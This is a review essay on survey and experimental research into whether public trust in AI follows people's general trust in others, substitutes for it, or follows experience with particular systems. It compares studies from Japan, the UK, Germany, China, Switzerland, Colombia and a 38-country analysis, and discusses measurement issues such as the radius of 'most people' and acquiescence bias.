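# Does Public Trust in AI Follow General Trust in Other People or Experience with Particular Systems?

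## What kinds of trust there are and how surveys measure them

Survey researchers use "trust in artificial intelligence (AI)" to mean a person's stated willingness to rely on AI systems, by acting on what they produce or giving them personal information, without knowing for certain how they will perform. This willingness varies widely. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 79% of respondents in Nigeria were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 25% in Finland.

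Three main accounts try to explain such differences. Under the spill-over hypothesis, people who trust other people and institutions extend that trust to AI. Under the substitution hypothesis, where people trust each other little, they turn to AI as an alternative. Under the experience account, people base their trust on how well the systems they use or hear about perform.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about how trust in AI will change. If trust rests on a general readiness to trust others, it should change slowly. Neither more reliable systems nor repeated failures would affect it much, and a country that is wary today would probably still be wary in ten years. If trust rests on experience, it should rise and fall with the performance of the systems, and a company that releases a bad product should lose trust. A regulator could then treat falling trust as a sign that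 something has gone wrong with the technology, whereas under the spill-over hypothesis it would mostly reflect changes in society.

### Trust in strangers, in acquaintances and in institutions

Much of the research starts from a definition that the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. Krueger, Riedl and colleagues (2025), in *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, word it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, in the belief that the other will perform a crucial action, even without monitoring. Trust in this sense requires vulnerability, so someone who can check every line of a translation doesn't need to trust the translator, because using the translator carries no risk. Researchers in this tradition hold that people judge whether another party deserves trust by its ability, benevolence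 and integrity.

Generalized trust, which many surveys call social trust or interpersonal trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, deserve trust. The psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi defined it as an ["expectation of goodwill and benign intent"], and in *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) they distinguished it from assurance, which rests on understanding the other person's incentives. A shopkeeper may rely on the same supplier for twenty years because the supplier would lose the account by cheating, and need not think the supplier is a good person. Trust in the Yamagishis' sense matters when incentives are unclear. They surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents and found that the Americans trusted people in general more, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations.

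Their questionnaire also has items on trust in people one knows. UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, a catalogue entry for the scale, lists "Most people are basically honest" as an item for general trust and "I trust a person I know well more than one whom I don't know" as an item for knowledge-based trust. Knowledge-based trust is close to particularized trust, which is limited to people one knows or groups one belongs to, such as family, friends and neighbours. A person can have a lot of particularized trust and almost no generalized trust.

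The political scientist Eric Uslaner has argued that generalized trust is a moral outlook that parents pass on early in life and that later dealings with particular people change very little. If he is right, and if trust in AI grows out of generalized trust, then using good or bad chatbots should hardly affect how much people trust AI. Robert Putnam, also a political scientist, brought generalized trust into public debate through the theory of social capital, the idea that trust and voluntary association make a society work. *Three forms of trust and their association*, by Newton and Zmerli, describes an argument that follows from this theory, that a slow erosion of trust among citizens explains why support for political leaders and governments has declined across much of the West. This is a spill-over hypothesis about trust in governments, and the literature on trust in AI now applies the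 same idea to AI.

Institutional trust, confidence in organisations such as governments, courts, universities and companies, is the hardest of the three to separate from trust in AI. Krueger and colleagues note that nobody is sure whether people who rate their trust in an AI system are judging the system, the company that developed it, or both. They also argue that benevolence and integrity cannot mean the same thing for a machine as for a person, because a machine has no intentions. Designers and regulators have to supply the equivalents, such as privacy protection and accountability. If so, trust in AI already includes some institutional trust.

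### Who counts as "most people"

Almost everything researchers know about generalized trust across countries comes from one survey question, which asks whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, trace it to the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who wrote it in 1948. The World Values Survey, in which a network of researchers repeats the same national surveys around the world, added the question in 1981.

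Answers vary widely between countries. In the World Values Survey, 39.6% of US respondents chose "most people can be trusted" in 2017, compared with 64.9% of Chinese respondents in 2018 and 7.7% of Cypriot respondents in 2019. Respondents are far more trusting of people they know. In the German sample, 94% completely or somewhat trusted people they knew personally.

Surveys don't tell respondents who "most people" are. One respondent may picture colleagues and neighbours and another the passengers on a train in another city, so both may answer yes to what are in effect different questions. *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) calls this the radius problem and estimates how broad a group respondents have in mind in each country. It uses items the World Values Survey had added on trust in in-groups, such as family and neighbours, and in out-groups, such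 as people one meets for the first time, and relates answers on these items to answers on "most people". If answers to the standard question go together mainly with trust in out-groups, respondents must have had strangers in mind, and if they go together with trust in in-groups, respondents were thinking of people closer to home.

In 41 of 51 countries, "most people" meant mainly out-groups, so the question measures roughly what its users want it to measure. But the circle of people respondents had in mind was much narrower in Confucian countries and wider in wealthy ones, and adjusting for this moved some countries a long way in the ranking. China's 64.9% may well reflect a lot of trust within a smaller circle.

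Lin and Gelfand go further and argue that the question assumes trust as Western societies practise it, a default belief in the good character of strangers, and so misses trust that people elsewhere build through relationships and obligations. Across five international datasets, three from surveys and two from experimental games, they report that measured trust is higher in countries that are culturally closer to the United States. This correlation fits their argument, but it would also appear if people in those countries do trust strangers more, for instance because their courts and police make strangers safer to deal with. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which people trusted strangers more after dealing with institutions that deter corruption.

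This matters for research on AI. Suppose that people in some country rely heavily on relatives and friends, answer the standard question by saying that one must be careful, and are enthusiastic about AI. The country will look like evidence that trust in machines substitutes for trust in people, but the standard question may have missed most of the trust that people there have in others.

### What surveys about AI measure

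Gillespie and colleagues' survey is the largest devoted to trust in AI. The University of Melbourne carried it out with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries filled in an online questionnaire, with between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents in each country. Dynata supplied the respondents from its research panels, and the researchers matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region, though the panels in emerging economies contain too many graduates. Professional translators translated the questions into each country's languages, and other translators translated them back into English as a check. Gillespie and colleagues report that KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the university funded the research and that the university team did it independently.

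Before answering the questions on trust, respondents read a short definition of AI and a description of one randomly assigned use: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general. Willingness to trust ranged from 42% for AI in hiring to 52% for AI in healthcare, so a survey that asked only about healthcare would show higher trust than one that asked only about hiring.

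The questionnaire measured several attitudes that headlines often run together:

- Willingness to trust, on a seven-item scale with questions such as how willing people are to rely on information from an AI system or to share information about themselves with it. 46% were willing.
- Perceived trustworthiness, on a nine-item scale that covers whether AI applications produce accurate output and whether they are safe and secure. 58% agreed that they are trustworthy.
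- Acceptance, a question about how far people accept or approve of the use of AI. 72% accepted it at least moderately.
- Worry, one of several emotions that people rated. 61% were at least moderately worried.

"Most people accept AI", "most people worry about AI" and "most people do not trust AI" would all be true of the same respondents in the same month. The results also depend on where the cut-off points are set. The 46% counted as willing to trust AI includes those who were only "somewhat willing". The study's headline figure of 54% who are wary combines the 35% who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. Only 33% reported high acceptance.

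More people rate AI systems as trustworthy (58%) than are willing to trust them (46%), as one would expect from the definition of trust. Gillespie and colleagues explain that rating a system as trustworthy carries no risk, while relying on it or giving it data exposes a person to harm. Even so, the two measures are very closely correlated, at .79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general rule and adds a third term. A judgement that a system is trustworthy leads to an attitude of trust, which may lead to trusting behaviour, such as following the system's advice. But people may say that they trust a system and never use it, or say that they distrust it and use it anyway. In one cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues review, participants reported less trust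 in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their own judgements about as much after advice from either. Many questionnaires also blur the terms by combining "Do you trust ChatGPT?" and "Is ChatGPT reliable?" into a single score. This is a serious flaw in a test of the experience account, because a scale that counts "it is reliable" as trust will almost automatically show that trust follows reliability.

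Behavioural measures avoid this problem but have a drawback. In the trust game, which experimental economists use to study generalized trust, one player decides how much money to send to an anonymous partner, the experimenter multiplies the sum, and the partner decides how much to send back. Some researchers have replaced the partner with an AI system. Everett and colleagues doubt that the result means the same thing as it does with a human partner, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does.

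Respondents may also differ in what they take AI to be. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents did not know that social media platforms use AI. An expert group of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, therefore recommended in its *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) that household surveys share one definition of AI and ask only about AI that people know they are using. In its 2026 World Poll, the polling company Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about their awareness and use of AI and their attitudes to it. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy in one country may confuse people in another where few have come across AI.

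Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of what drives trust in AI does not include generalized trust, another gap that affects much of the evidence. The model has four groups of causes: knowledge of AI, its expected benefits, its perceived risks, and confidence in institutions and safeguards. Comparing their country figures with generalized trust therefore requires data from another survey, usually the World Values Survey, which has different respondents and was conducted in a different year.

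### The same dispute over governments

Political scientists have debated a similar question about trust in governments and parliaments. According to cultural theories, this trust comes from outside politics, because people learn early in life whether to trust others and then apply that to institutions. According to institutional theories, people trust institutions that perform well and stop trusting those that do not.

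Mishler and Rose (2001), in *What Are the Origins of Political Trust?*, tested cultural and institutional explanations of political trust against each other in ten post-Communist countries of Eastern and Central Europe and the former Soviet Union. These countries suited the test because they had replaced their institutions within a few years, while their citizens had grown up under the old ones. Mishler and Rose combined national figures on economic and political performance with survey data on trust in other people, upbringing, and how individuals judged their country's performance. The evidence clearly favoured the institutional explanations, and individuals' own judgements of performance explained political trust best. Cultural explanations had little support in comparisons of either countries or individuals. Mishler and Rose were cautiously optimistic that new democracies could earn trust.

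This result may apply to AI, which is also new and which no adult today learned to trust or distrust as a child. Performance may count most for new institutions, because nobody has inherited an opinion of them, and the result can look different where institutions are old. Stals and van Alebeek, in *Is trust learned or earned?*, followed Dutch secondary school pupils from the age of 12 to 16, between 2018 and 2022. At 12, the pupils already ranked the police and the courts above politicians, much as adults do. They had learned this ranking rather than worked it out themselves, since they had almost no political experience. Pupils with more political knowledge, and those in the pre-academic track, later moved away from the shared ranking towards their own judgements. Trust in AI could develop in the same way, with people first taking their opinion from family, films or the news, then forming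 a more personal one after using the systems for a while.

The spill-over account corresponds roughly to the cultural theories, and the experience account to the institutional theories. Substitution has no obvious counterpart in the older dispute, because a citizen who distrusts the government cannot easily switch to another one.

### What each account predicts

Three comparisons can tell the accounts apart: between countries, between persons within one country, and over time.

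| Account | Between countries | Between persons | Over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill-over | More trust in AI where people trust each other and their institutions | People who trust others and institutions trust AI more, even with equal experience of it | Slow change, in step with trust in people and institutions |
| Substitution | More trust in AI where people trust each other little | People who distrust others trust AI more | Trust in AI rises as trust in people or institutions falls |
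| Experience | More trust in AI where systems serve people well, whatever the level of generalized trust | People who have had good results from a system trust it more | Trust follows performance and falls after visible errors |

Comparisons between countries and comparisons between people can give opposite results even when the data are correct. In an invented example, 20% of people in one country say that most people can be trusted and 60% trust AI, while in a second country the figures are 60% and 40%. Trust in AI is higher where trust in people is lower, which could suggest that distrust of people increases trust in AI. Within the first country, however, 70% of those who trust people also trust AI, against 57.5% of the rest. In the second, the figures are 45% and 32.5%. In both countries, those who trust people are 12.5 points more likely to trust AI. Something else, perhaps faster economic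 growth or more useful applications, raises trust in AI across the whole first country and hides the spill-over among individuals. Because spill-over and substitution are mainly claims about what goes on in a person's mind, the person-level comparison is the better test of both.

The usual survey questions are a poor test of the substitution hypothesis, which is about trust in AI compared with trust in a human alternative. A man who distrusts officials may rate his trust in them at two out of seven and his trust in an AI system at four, and prefer that the AI system decide his benefit claim. If researchers ask only how willing he is to trust AI, they will record a middling four and miss this preference. To detect it, they have to ask about the official and the AI system side by side.

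The spill-over account predicts slow change only for the part of trust in AI that comes from generalized trust. If Mishler and Rose are right that trust in institutions responds to performance, trust in AI that comes from confidence in a government or a company could drop within weeks of a scandal, even among people who have never used the system. A quick fall would therefore not prove the experience account. Researchers would also need to know whether trust fell among people who saw the system fail or among those who lost faith in its maker.

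Most available data cannot follow individuals in this way. Gillespie and colleagues repeated some questions from their 2022 survey in 17 countries, but with new respondents each time, so they can show that a country's average has changed but not which people changed their minds. Within a single survey, a link between use and trust could arise because good experience produced the trust or because people who were already trusting were the ones who tried the systems. Separating these explanations requires either a panel, in which researchers question the same people again, or an experiment, in which researchers decide who uses which systems.

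## Do people who trust others also trust AI?

The spill-over hypothesis predicts that, within any one country, people who trust strangers also trust AI more. Most surveys that allow this comparison show a small difference in that direction. One study found no link and a few found the opposite, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers asked their questions.

### The size of the link

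The most detailed evidence comes from *Beyond the machine* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), which is based on online panel surveys of 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024. Respondents answered the question "how much do you trust artificial intelligence?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). They also answered the standard question about "most people" on a seven-point scale, which captures more variation than a choice between two answers, and reported their trust in the national government and in university scientists.

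For each country, Pickering and colleagues then estimated a linear regression, a statistical model that predicts a respondent's trust in AI from several other answers. The coefficient on an answer is the predicted change in trust in AI when that answer rises by one point and the others stay the same. They started with the three kinds of trust, age, gender, education, political position, household finances and willingness to take risks. They then added, one after another, respondents' sense that they know how AI can help them, fear of AI, optimism about AI and, for people in work, the belief that AI will replace their job.

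In the first model, the coefficient on trust in people was 0.110 in Japan and 0.097 in the UK. If there were no link, chance would produce coefficients this large in fewer than one survey in a thousand. But the coefficients are small. Other answers being equal, a Japanese respondent who gives "most people" a 6 would rate AI only 0.44 points higher than one who gives them a 2, and in the UK the gap would be 0.39 points.

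The later blocks hardly changed the coefficients on trust in people, which were 0.114 and 0.088 in the final model. Other predictors were much less stable. In the UK, for example, the coefficient on knowing how AI can help fell from 0.232 to 0.020 by the time optimism had entered the model. Any effect of trust in people therefore seems to be separate from how hopeful or afraid respondents are about AI.

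Comparing trust in people with the other kinds of trust takes one more step, because answers to some questions are more spread out than answers to others. The usual remedy is to express everything in standard deviations, a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average. One multiplies the coefficient by the standard deviation of the predictor and divides by the standard deviation of trust in AI. For trust in people in Japan that is 0.110 × 1.53 ÷ 1.24, or about 0.14. The same calculation for the rest of the opening model gives these effects:

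| One standard deviation more of | Japan: change in trust in AI | UK: change in trust in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in people | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Trust in the government | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Trust in university scientists | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Trust in people has the smallest effect of the three in both countries, and in Japan trust in university scientists has about twice the effect. Optimism about AI matters even more in the UK, where one standard deviation more optimism goes with 0.39 more trust in AI. That comparison is a little unfair, since the optimism scale includes how comfortable people feel with AI, which is close to trusting it.

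The effects of 0.14 and 0.11 may also be too low, because the model holds trust in the government and scientists constant. Suppose that trusting parents bring up a child who trusts strangers, and that this leads her as an adult to trust the government and scientists, and through them AI. Her trust in AI would come entirely from trust in people, but most of it would appear in the model as an effect of trust in the government and scientists. If instead honest institutions teach people to trust strangers, then the controls are right, and leaving them out would make trust in people look too important. Pickering and colleagues make no causal claim, and answers collected at one time can't show which explanation is right.

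The result is more convincing because it holds in two such different countries. Japanese respondents trusted AI more than British respondents did and trusted people less, but within each country the link between the two kinds of trust had the same direction and nearly the same size.

### Is a correlation of 0.2 small?

The link looks somewhat larger without any controls. Montag, Becker and Li (2024), in *On trust in humans and trust in artificial intelligence*, compared the two in samples of 954 people in Germany and 535 in Singapore. Trust in humans and trust in AI shared about 4% of their variance in Germany and 11% in Singapore, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.2 and 0.33.

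If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means that about 56 of every 100 people in the half of a population that trusts others more are also in the upper half for trust in AI, compared with 44 of every 100 in the less trusting half. At 0.33, the figures are about 61 and 39. Guessing a German's view of AI from her view of strangers would be a little more accurate than a coin toss. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, also cites a positive link found by Choung, David and Ross (2023).

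The best-known evidence against a link comes from an earlier study, *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated* (Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues, 2023), of 90 young men in China recruited for a brain-imaging project on problematic gaming. The men filled in the eight trust items of a standard personality inventory. They also rated the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and their trust in eight products, including Apple's Siri, Google's self-driving car and four androids built to look like people. The correlations between trust in humans and trust in AI were close to zero.

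Magnetic resonance scans of the same men supported the same conclusion. Men who trusted people more had lower grey matter density in a group of regions including the thalamus and dorsal striatum (rank correlation about −0.24), but trust in AI had no detectable association with brain structure.

The study had only 90 participants. At that size, a measured correlation of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.21, so the result is compatible with no link and also with the link that Montag and his co-authors later found in Germany. The small sample also weakens the evidence from the scans, and the researchers call the findings preliminary and want other teams to replicate them. The study does rule out a strong link, at least for young Chinese men.

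Whether a correlation of 0.2 is small depends on what one expects. *Generalized trust as a foundation for online trust* (2025), by sociologists at the University of Graz, offers a comparison from outside AI. It examines how far trust in people in general carries over to people met only on the internet. Trust should carry over easily here, since strangers online are still people. In early 2024, 1,434 Austrian internet users rated from 0 to 10 their trust in people in general and in people they communicate with online but have never met. The correlation was 0.22. It was 0.16 in trial data that the survey's developers collected in 2022 from 4,055 respondents in Austria, Greece, Poland, the Philippines and South Africa, with looser sampling.

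The Graz team also ran regressions, in which generalized trust was the strongest predictor of online trust. Its standardised effect was 0.21 in Austria and 0.12 in the five-country data, similar in range to the effects on trust in AI in Japan and the UK. Oddly, adding generalized trust to the Austrian model raised the explained variation in online trust only from 14.4% to 14.5%, much less than an effect of 0.21 would normally add. The team concluded that online trust is an extension of generalized trust.

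Montag and his co-authors had looked at a correlation of about the same size and stressed how little the two kinds of trust overlap. Both descriptions are fair. Generalized trust seems to carry over to AI about as well as to strangers on the internet, and in both cases it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The spill-over hypothesis fits these data only if it treats trust in people as one of several sources of trust in AI, not the main one.

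### Family, friends and strangers

The spill-over hypothesis doesn't make clear whether someone with a lot of particularized trust but little generalized trust should trust AI. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) provides the main evidence, from an online survey of 289 Chinese and 288 American adults. Participants rated family and close friends, more distant relatives and ordinary friends, strangers, and two kinds of AI on a five-point scale from "very untrustworthy" to "very trustworthy". The two kinds were "embodied" AI, such as robot vacuum cleaners and drones, and "disembodied" AI, such as chatbots.

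On average, participants in both countries trusted AI less than intimates but more than strangers. Chinese participants' average trust ratings were 4.5 for intimates, 4.1 for embodied AI, 3.9 for disembodied AI, 3.2 for acquaintances and 2.3 for strangers. The American averages, in the same order, were 4.4, 3.5, 3.3, 3.2 and 2.3. American participants thus trusted disembodied AI, such as chatbots, about as much as acquaintances and much more than strangers.

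These averages don't show whether the people who trust others more are the ones who trust AI more. For that one needs the correlations between the ratings:

| Trust in | Embodied AI, China | Disembodied AI, China | Embodied AI, US | Disembodied AI, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimates | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Acquaintances | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Strangers | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

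All twelve are positive, some above and some below the German figure of 0.2. They show no clear order, and with fewer than 300 people in each country, differences of a few hundredths mean nothing. In this study, particularized trust, such as trust in one's own family, goes with trust in AI just as much as generalized trust in strangers does. This counts against the idea that trust in AI grows out of a belief in the goodwill of strangers, because trust in strangers should then be the better predictor. Either a broad inclination to trust affects all of these ratings, or something about the rating task raises them together.

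Zhang and colleagues also measured that inclination directly, with four statements about preferring to trust others. Among the Chinese participants, it predicted trust in family, friends, strangers and embodied AI, but not in disembodied AI. Among the Americans, it predicted trust in all three groups of people but in neither kind of AI. The American result deserves caution because the Americans' answers to the four statements were very inconsistent with one another. The measure's internal consistency was 0.26, where researchers usually look for 0.7 or more, and a measure that noisy can easily miss a weak relationship.

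Zhang and colleagues asked participants how often other people had deceived them and how much it had affected them. Under the substitution hypothesis, people turn to machines because humans have let them down, so those with the worst experiences should trust AI more. Chinese participants with worse experiences trusted strangers, friends and family less, and AI slightly less as well. Among Americans, the link with trust in AI was also negative but weaker. In the Chinese sample, that link disappeared when the researchers controlled for how often people used AI, which they could do for only 146 participants.

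The participants were young, averaging about 28 years old, and 96% of the Chinese participants had at least an undergraduate education. The samples probably don't include people who live mainly among relatives and neighbours, for whom particularized trust is thought to matter most.

### A negative link in Switzerland

In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) expected trust in people to lower trust in AI. They reasoned that someone who believes other people are honest has less reason to want a machine in their place. In March 2025 they surveyed 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland and found that general trust lowered trust in AI, but less than they had predicted.

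They use "general trust" for generalized trust and "social trust" for confidence in the companies that provide AI and the authorities that regulate it, which is a form of institutional trust. In their survey, social trust in this sense raised trust in AI. Pickering and colleagues, however, use "general social trust" for the belief that most people can be trusted. A reader who applied that meaning to the Swiss survey would conclude that its data show spill-over from trust in people, when they show the reverse.

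The result also depends on how Michel and Siegrist scored the answers. Their six-item scale includes statements that express distrust, such as "If given a chance, most people would try to take advantage of you". Researchers must reverse the answers to these statements before adding up the scores, so that agreement counts as low trust. Michel and Siegrist treat high scores as trust, but their description of the scale doesn't mention the reversal. If they skipped it, correcting the error would flip the sign of the result, and the study would show that people who distrust others trust AI less, as spill-over predicts.

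A second finding suggests that the researchers did reverse the answers. They also measured what they call AI-distrust, which is agreement that AI can intentionally do bad things and intentionally give wrong advice. General trust had a small negative effect on this too, so people who distrust others tended to be both more trusting and more suspicious of AI.

This makes little sense as a set of opinions, but we would expect it if some respondents tend to agree with any statement. Such respondents agree that most people would take advantage of you, so they get a low general trust score after the reversal. They also agree both that AI is trustworthy and that it can intentionally do bad things. Without the reversal, a habit of agreeing would have made both effects positive. For the effect on AI-distrust, Michel and Siegrist suggest instead that respondents may have been thinking of the people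 who program AI to do harm, and trusting people don't expect others to do that. Both explanations could be partly right.

The habit of agreeing is one form of a wider problem, and in most of the other studies it pushes the result the opposite way. Respondents who give high marks to everything will rate friends, strangers and AI highly, which alone produces a positive correlation. The American sample of Zhang and colleagues allows a rough check on how much this matters. The habit should also raise the correlation between trust in intimates and trust in strangers, but that correlation was only 0.14, so the habit probably doesn't explain all of the link with AI. The check is rough because most people rate their family near the top of the scale, which leaves the habit little room to raise those ratings further.

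In Pickering and colleagues' survey, the questions about university scientists and AI had the same format, which may explain some of the large effect of trust in scientists in Japan. Controlling for trust in scientists should also have removed part of the habit of answering similar questions alike from the effect of trust in people. This is a reason to prefer the regression results of 0.14 and 0.11 to the simple correlations, though the same controls may remove some real spill-over from trust in people to trust in AI.

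The Swiss study may also have found a weaker link between trust in people and trust in AI because its model includes general confidence, a belief that society will cope with the future. The study measured this with statements such as "Altogether, we live in a safe and secure time". People who trust others probably agree with such statements more often, and the model does not credit this overlap to either factor. General confidence raised trust in AI slightly, so including it may have hidden some of the positive influence of trust in people. The Japanese and British surveys did not measure general confidence.

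The AI-trust scale is also unusual. Respondents scored highly if they agreed that "AI is perfect", that it makes fair decisions and that it can assess the consequences of its actions. In Everett and colleagues' terms, these are judgements of trustworthiness, and a well-informed person would reject some of them however willing she was to use the technology. Pickering and colleagues simply asked people how much they trust AI, and a person can sensibly answer 5 to that question while disagreeing that AI is perfect.

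### Do people who distrust others prefer AI?

Michel and Siegrist also tested whether people who distrust others prefer AI to humans, as the substitution claim implies. Swiss respondents moved a slider between "100% human" and "100% AI" for each of 17 tasks. Searching for information had the highest average, at 67, and delivering a court judgment the lowest, at 22. For medical diagnosis, court judgments and the other tasks that the researchers grouped as objective, general trust had no significant direct effect on these preferences, only a small indirect effect through trust in AI. People who distrusted others were not noticeably more willing to leave these tasks to AI.

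American evidence on content moderation, the removal of harmful posts from social media, looks more favourable to substitution. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, the communication researchers Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar showed 676 participants a post that a moderation system had either flagged as hate speech or suicidal, or left alone. They told participants that an AI system, a human or both together had made the decision. Participants with less trust in other people had more trust in the AI's classifications, according to Penn State's summary, *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Molina and Sundar attributed this to a stereotype that machines are accurate and free of ideological bias. Experienced users of information technology tended to trust the AI less, because they doubted that machines can detect nuance in language.

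Content moderation is a special case because many Americans suspect human moderators of political bias. This gives people who distrust others a specific reason to think a machine would be unbiased. They may see no such advantage in an AI system that drives a car.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) reports a study of 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia. The students chose a guide for each of 30 situations, from finding out when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on somebody. They could choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a friend of their own age, an adult or a priest. They chose adults 35% of the time and AI 28%. Students with less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often, which the researchers call "deferred trust".

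The design makes this almost inevitable, because a student who must pick one of five guides and distrusts the three human ones has only the chatbot and the voice assistant left. With 55 students and a separate statistical model for each guide in each of 30 situations, some strong patterns will also appear by chance.

The Colombian result is still compatible with spill-over, as the Japanese figures show. In Japan, trust in AI was 0.11 points lower for every point less of trust in people. If two respondents are alike except that one gives "most people" a 5 and the other a 2, the second will rate people 3 points lower but AI only about 0.3 points lower. For her, AI therefore gains about 2.7 points relative to people, although she trusts it less than the first respondent does. (This treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other, which is only roughly true.) Whenever trust in AI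 falls less steeply than trust in people, distrustful people will rate AI higher relative to other people, even though distrust has not raised their trust in AI.

A forced choice between a chatbot and a priest therefore can't confirm the stronger substitution claim, that distrust of people drives people towards AI. Confirming that claim would require evidence that distrustful people trust AI more in absolute terms than trusting people do. The moderation experiment found this for one task, and the Swiss survey found it for AI in general, subject to the doubts about its scale described above. In the surveys from Japan, the UK, Germany, Singapore, China and the United States that asked about trust in AI as such, people who trusted others more also tended to trust AI more.

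### What people picture when asked about AI

Pickering and colleagues asked about "artificial intelligence" without defining it, reasonably explaining that most people don't distinguish between its types. Michel and Siegrist defined AI by tasks that normally need human intelligence, and their questionnaire asked respondents to imagine it as a judge or a doctor. People who like and trust others could plausibly be less positive about AI in those roles than in a survey where they might have a translation app in mind.

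How human the machine seems may also matter. In the 2023 study by Montag and colleagues, the only hint of a link with trust in people was for androids that looked East Asian, like the participants, and it was not statistically significant. In the Chinese sample of Zhang and colleagues, the general inclination to trust others predicted trust in AI with a body but not in AI without one. Both findings would fit the idea that the more a machine resembles a person, the more people treat it like one and extend their trust in people to it.

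The evidence for this is thin, and the categories overlapped. The examples of AI with a body included smart speakers, but Tmall Genie, a smart speaker, was listed among the examples without one. Chatbots are a harder case because they have no body but talk like a person. None of the eight products that the 90 young men rated was a chatbot of that kind, and Montag and colleagues thought a link might appear as products became more human-like. Researchers could test this directly by asking the same people about several named systems, such as a chatbot, a route planner and software that reads X-rays, and comparing how well trust in strangers predicts trust in each.

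## General trust in people and trust in AI compared across countries

Within most countries studied, people who trust others trust AI slightly more. Across countries, however, trust in AI is higher where fewer people say that most people can be trusted. The main evidence is *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), published in the German computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. It matched World Values Survey data on trust in people with Gillespie and colleagues' data on trust in AI for 38 countries.

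### How strong the correlation is

Across countries, the correlation between general trust in people and trust in AI was −0.346. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the countries' rank order and so limits the influence of extreme cases, was somewhat stronger at −0.406. A Theil–Sen regression, which uses the median slope between all pairs of countries, also sloped downwards. The negative link therefore doesn't come from a few outliers.

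The link is still modest. Squaring −0.346 gives 0.12, so differences in trust in people account for about 12% of the variance in trust in AI between countries. If we split the 38 countries into the 19 with lower trust in people and the 19 with higher trust, we would expect a correlation of this size to place 11 or 12 countries from the first group in the upper half for trust in AI, and 7 or 8 from the second.

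The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 38 countries. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here gives −0.361. The standard error of z is 1/√(38 − 3), or 0.169. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval for z from −0.692 to −0.030. Converted back into correlations, the interval is about −0.60 to −0.03, so the true link could be strong or almost nonexistent.

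Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats each country as an independent case. Denmark, Norway and Sweden share much of their history and many of their institutions, as do Chile, Argentina and Colombia, so the 38 countries provide less information than 38 unrelated countries would.

### What substitution would mean for a whole country

According to the 38-country study, its results support the substitution hypothesis, in which AI makes up for people and institutions that seem unreliable. One possible explanation is that in countries where strangers often cheat, dealing with a clerk, a landlord or an employer is risky, whereas a machine doesn't take bribes or favour relatives. People there would have more to gain from leaving a decision to AI, and so would be more willing to rely on it.

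*Conditional Values* (2026) calls this a substitution pathway, in which people who distrust human intermediaries find AI attractive by comparison. It cites an experiment by Molina and Sundar as direct evidence that this can happen in one domain, content moderation.

The hypothesis has two versions. In the personal version, individuals turn to AI because they distrust other people. Most surveys that compare individuals count against this, since distrustful people usually trust AI a little less. In the contextual version, trust in AI depends on how people in the country actually behave. If officials are corrupt, even someone who trusts strangers may prefer a machine at the benefits office. Trust in AI then rises among trusting and distrustful people alike, so individuals who trust other people more can still trust AI more. Person-level surveys therefore can't refute the contextual version,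 and it is the one that the 38-country correlation could support.

The hypothesis that distrust drives people towards AI is less well supported for distrust of institutions than for distrust of people. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study from Taiwan in which people with little trust in government and business also trusted AI less, and cross-national work in which scepticism about national institutions extended to AI. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) argues that trust in institutions does not automatically carry over to AI, but this does not imply that distrust of institutions drives people towards it.

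### Japan and the United Kingdom trade places

In Pickering and colleagues' survey, trust in people and trust in AI were negatively related between Japan and Britain but positively related within each country. On seven-point scales, the average Japanese respondent trusted people less than the average British respondent did (3.12 against 3.52) but trusted AI more (3.41 against 2.48). Within each country, respondents who trusted people more also trusted AI more, by about 0.1 points for each extra point of trust in people.

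Japan's trust in AI was 0.93 points higher than Britain's. Based on that 0.1 alone, Japan's lower trust in people would have made it about 0.04 points lower. Something other than trust in people must therefore raise Japanese trust in AI by nearly a full point relative to Britain's.

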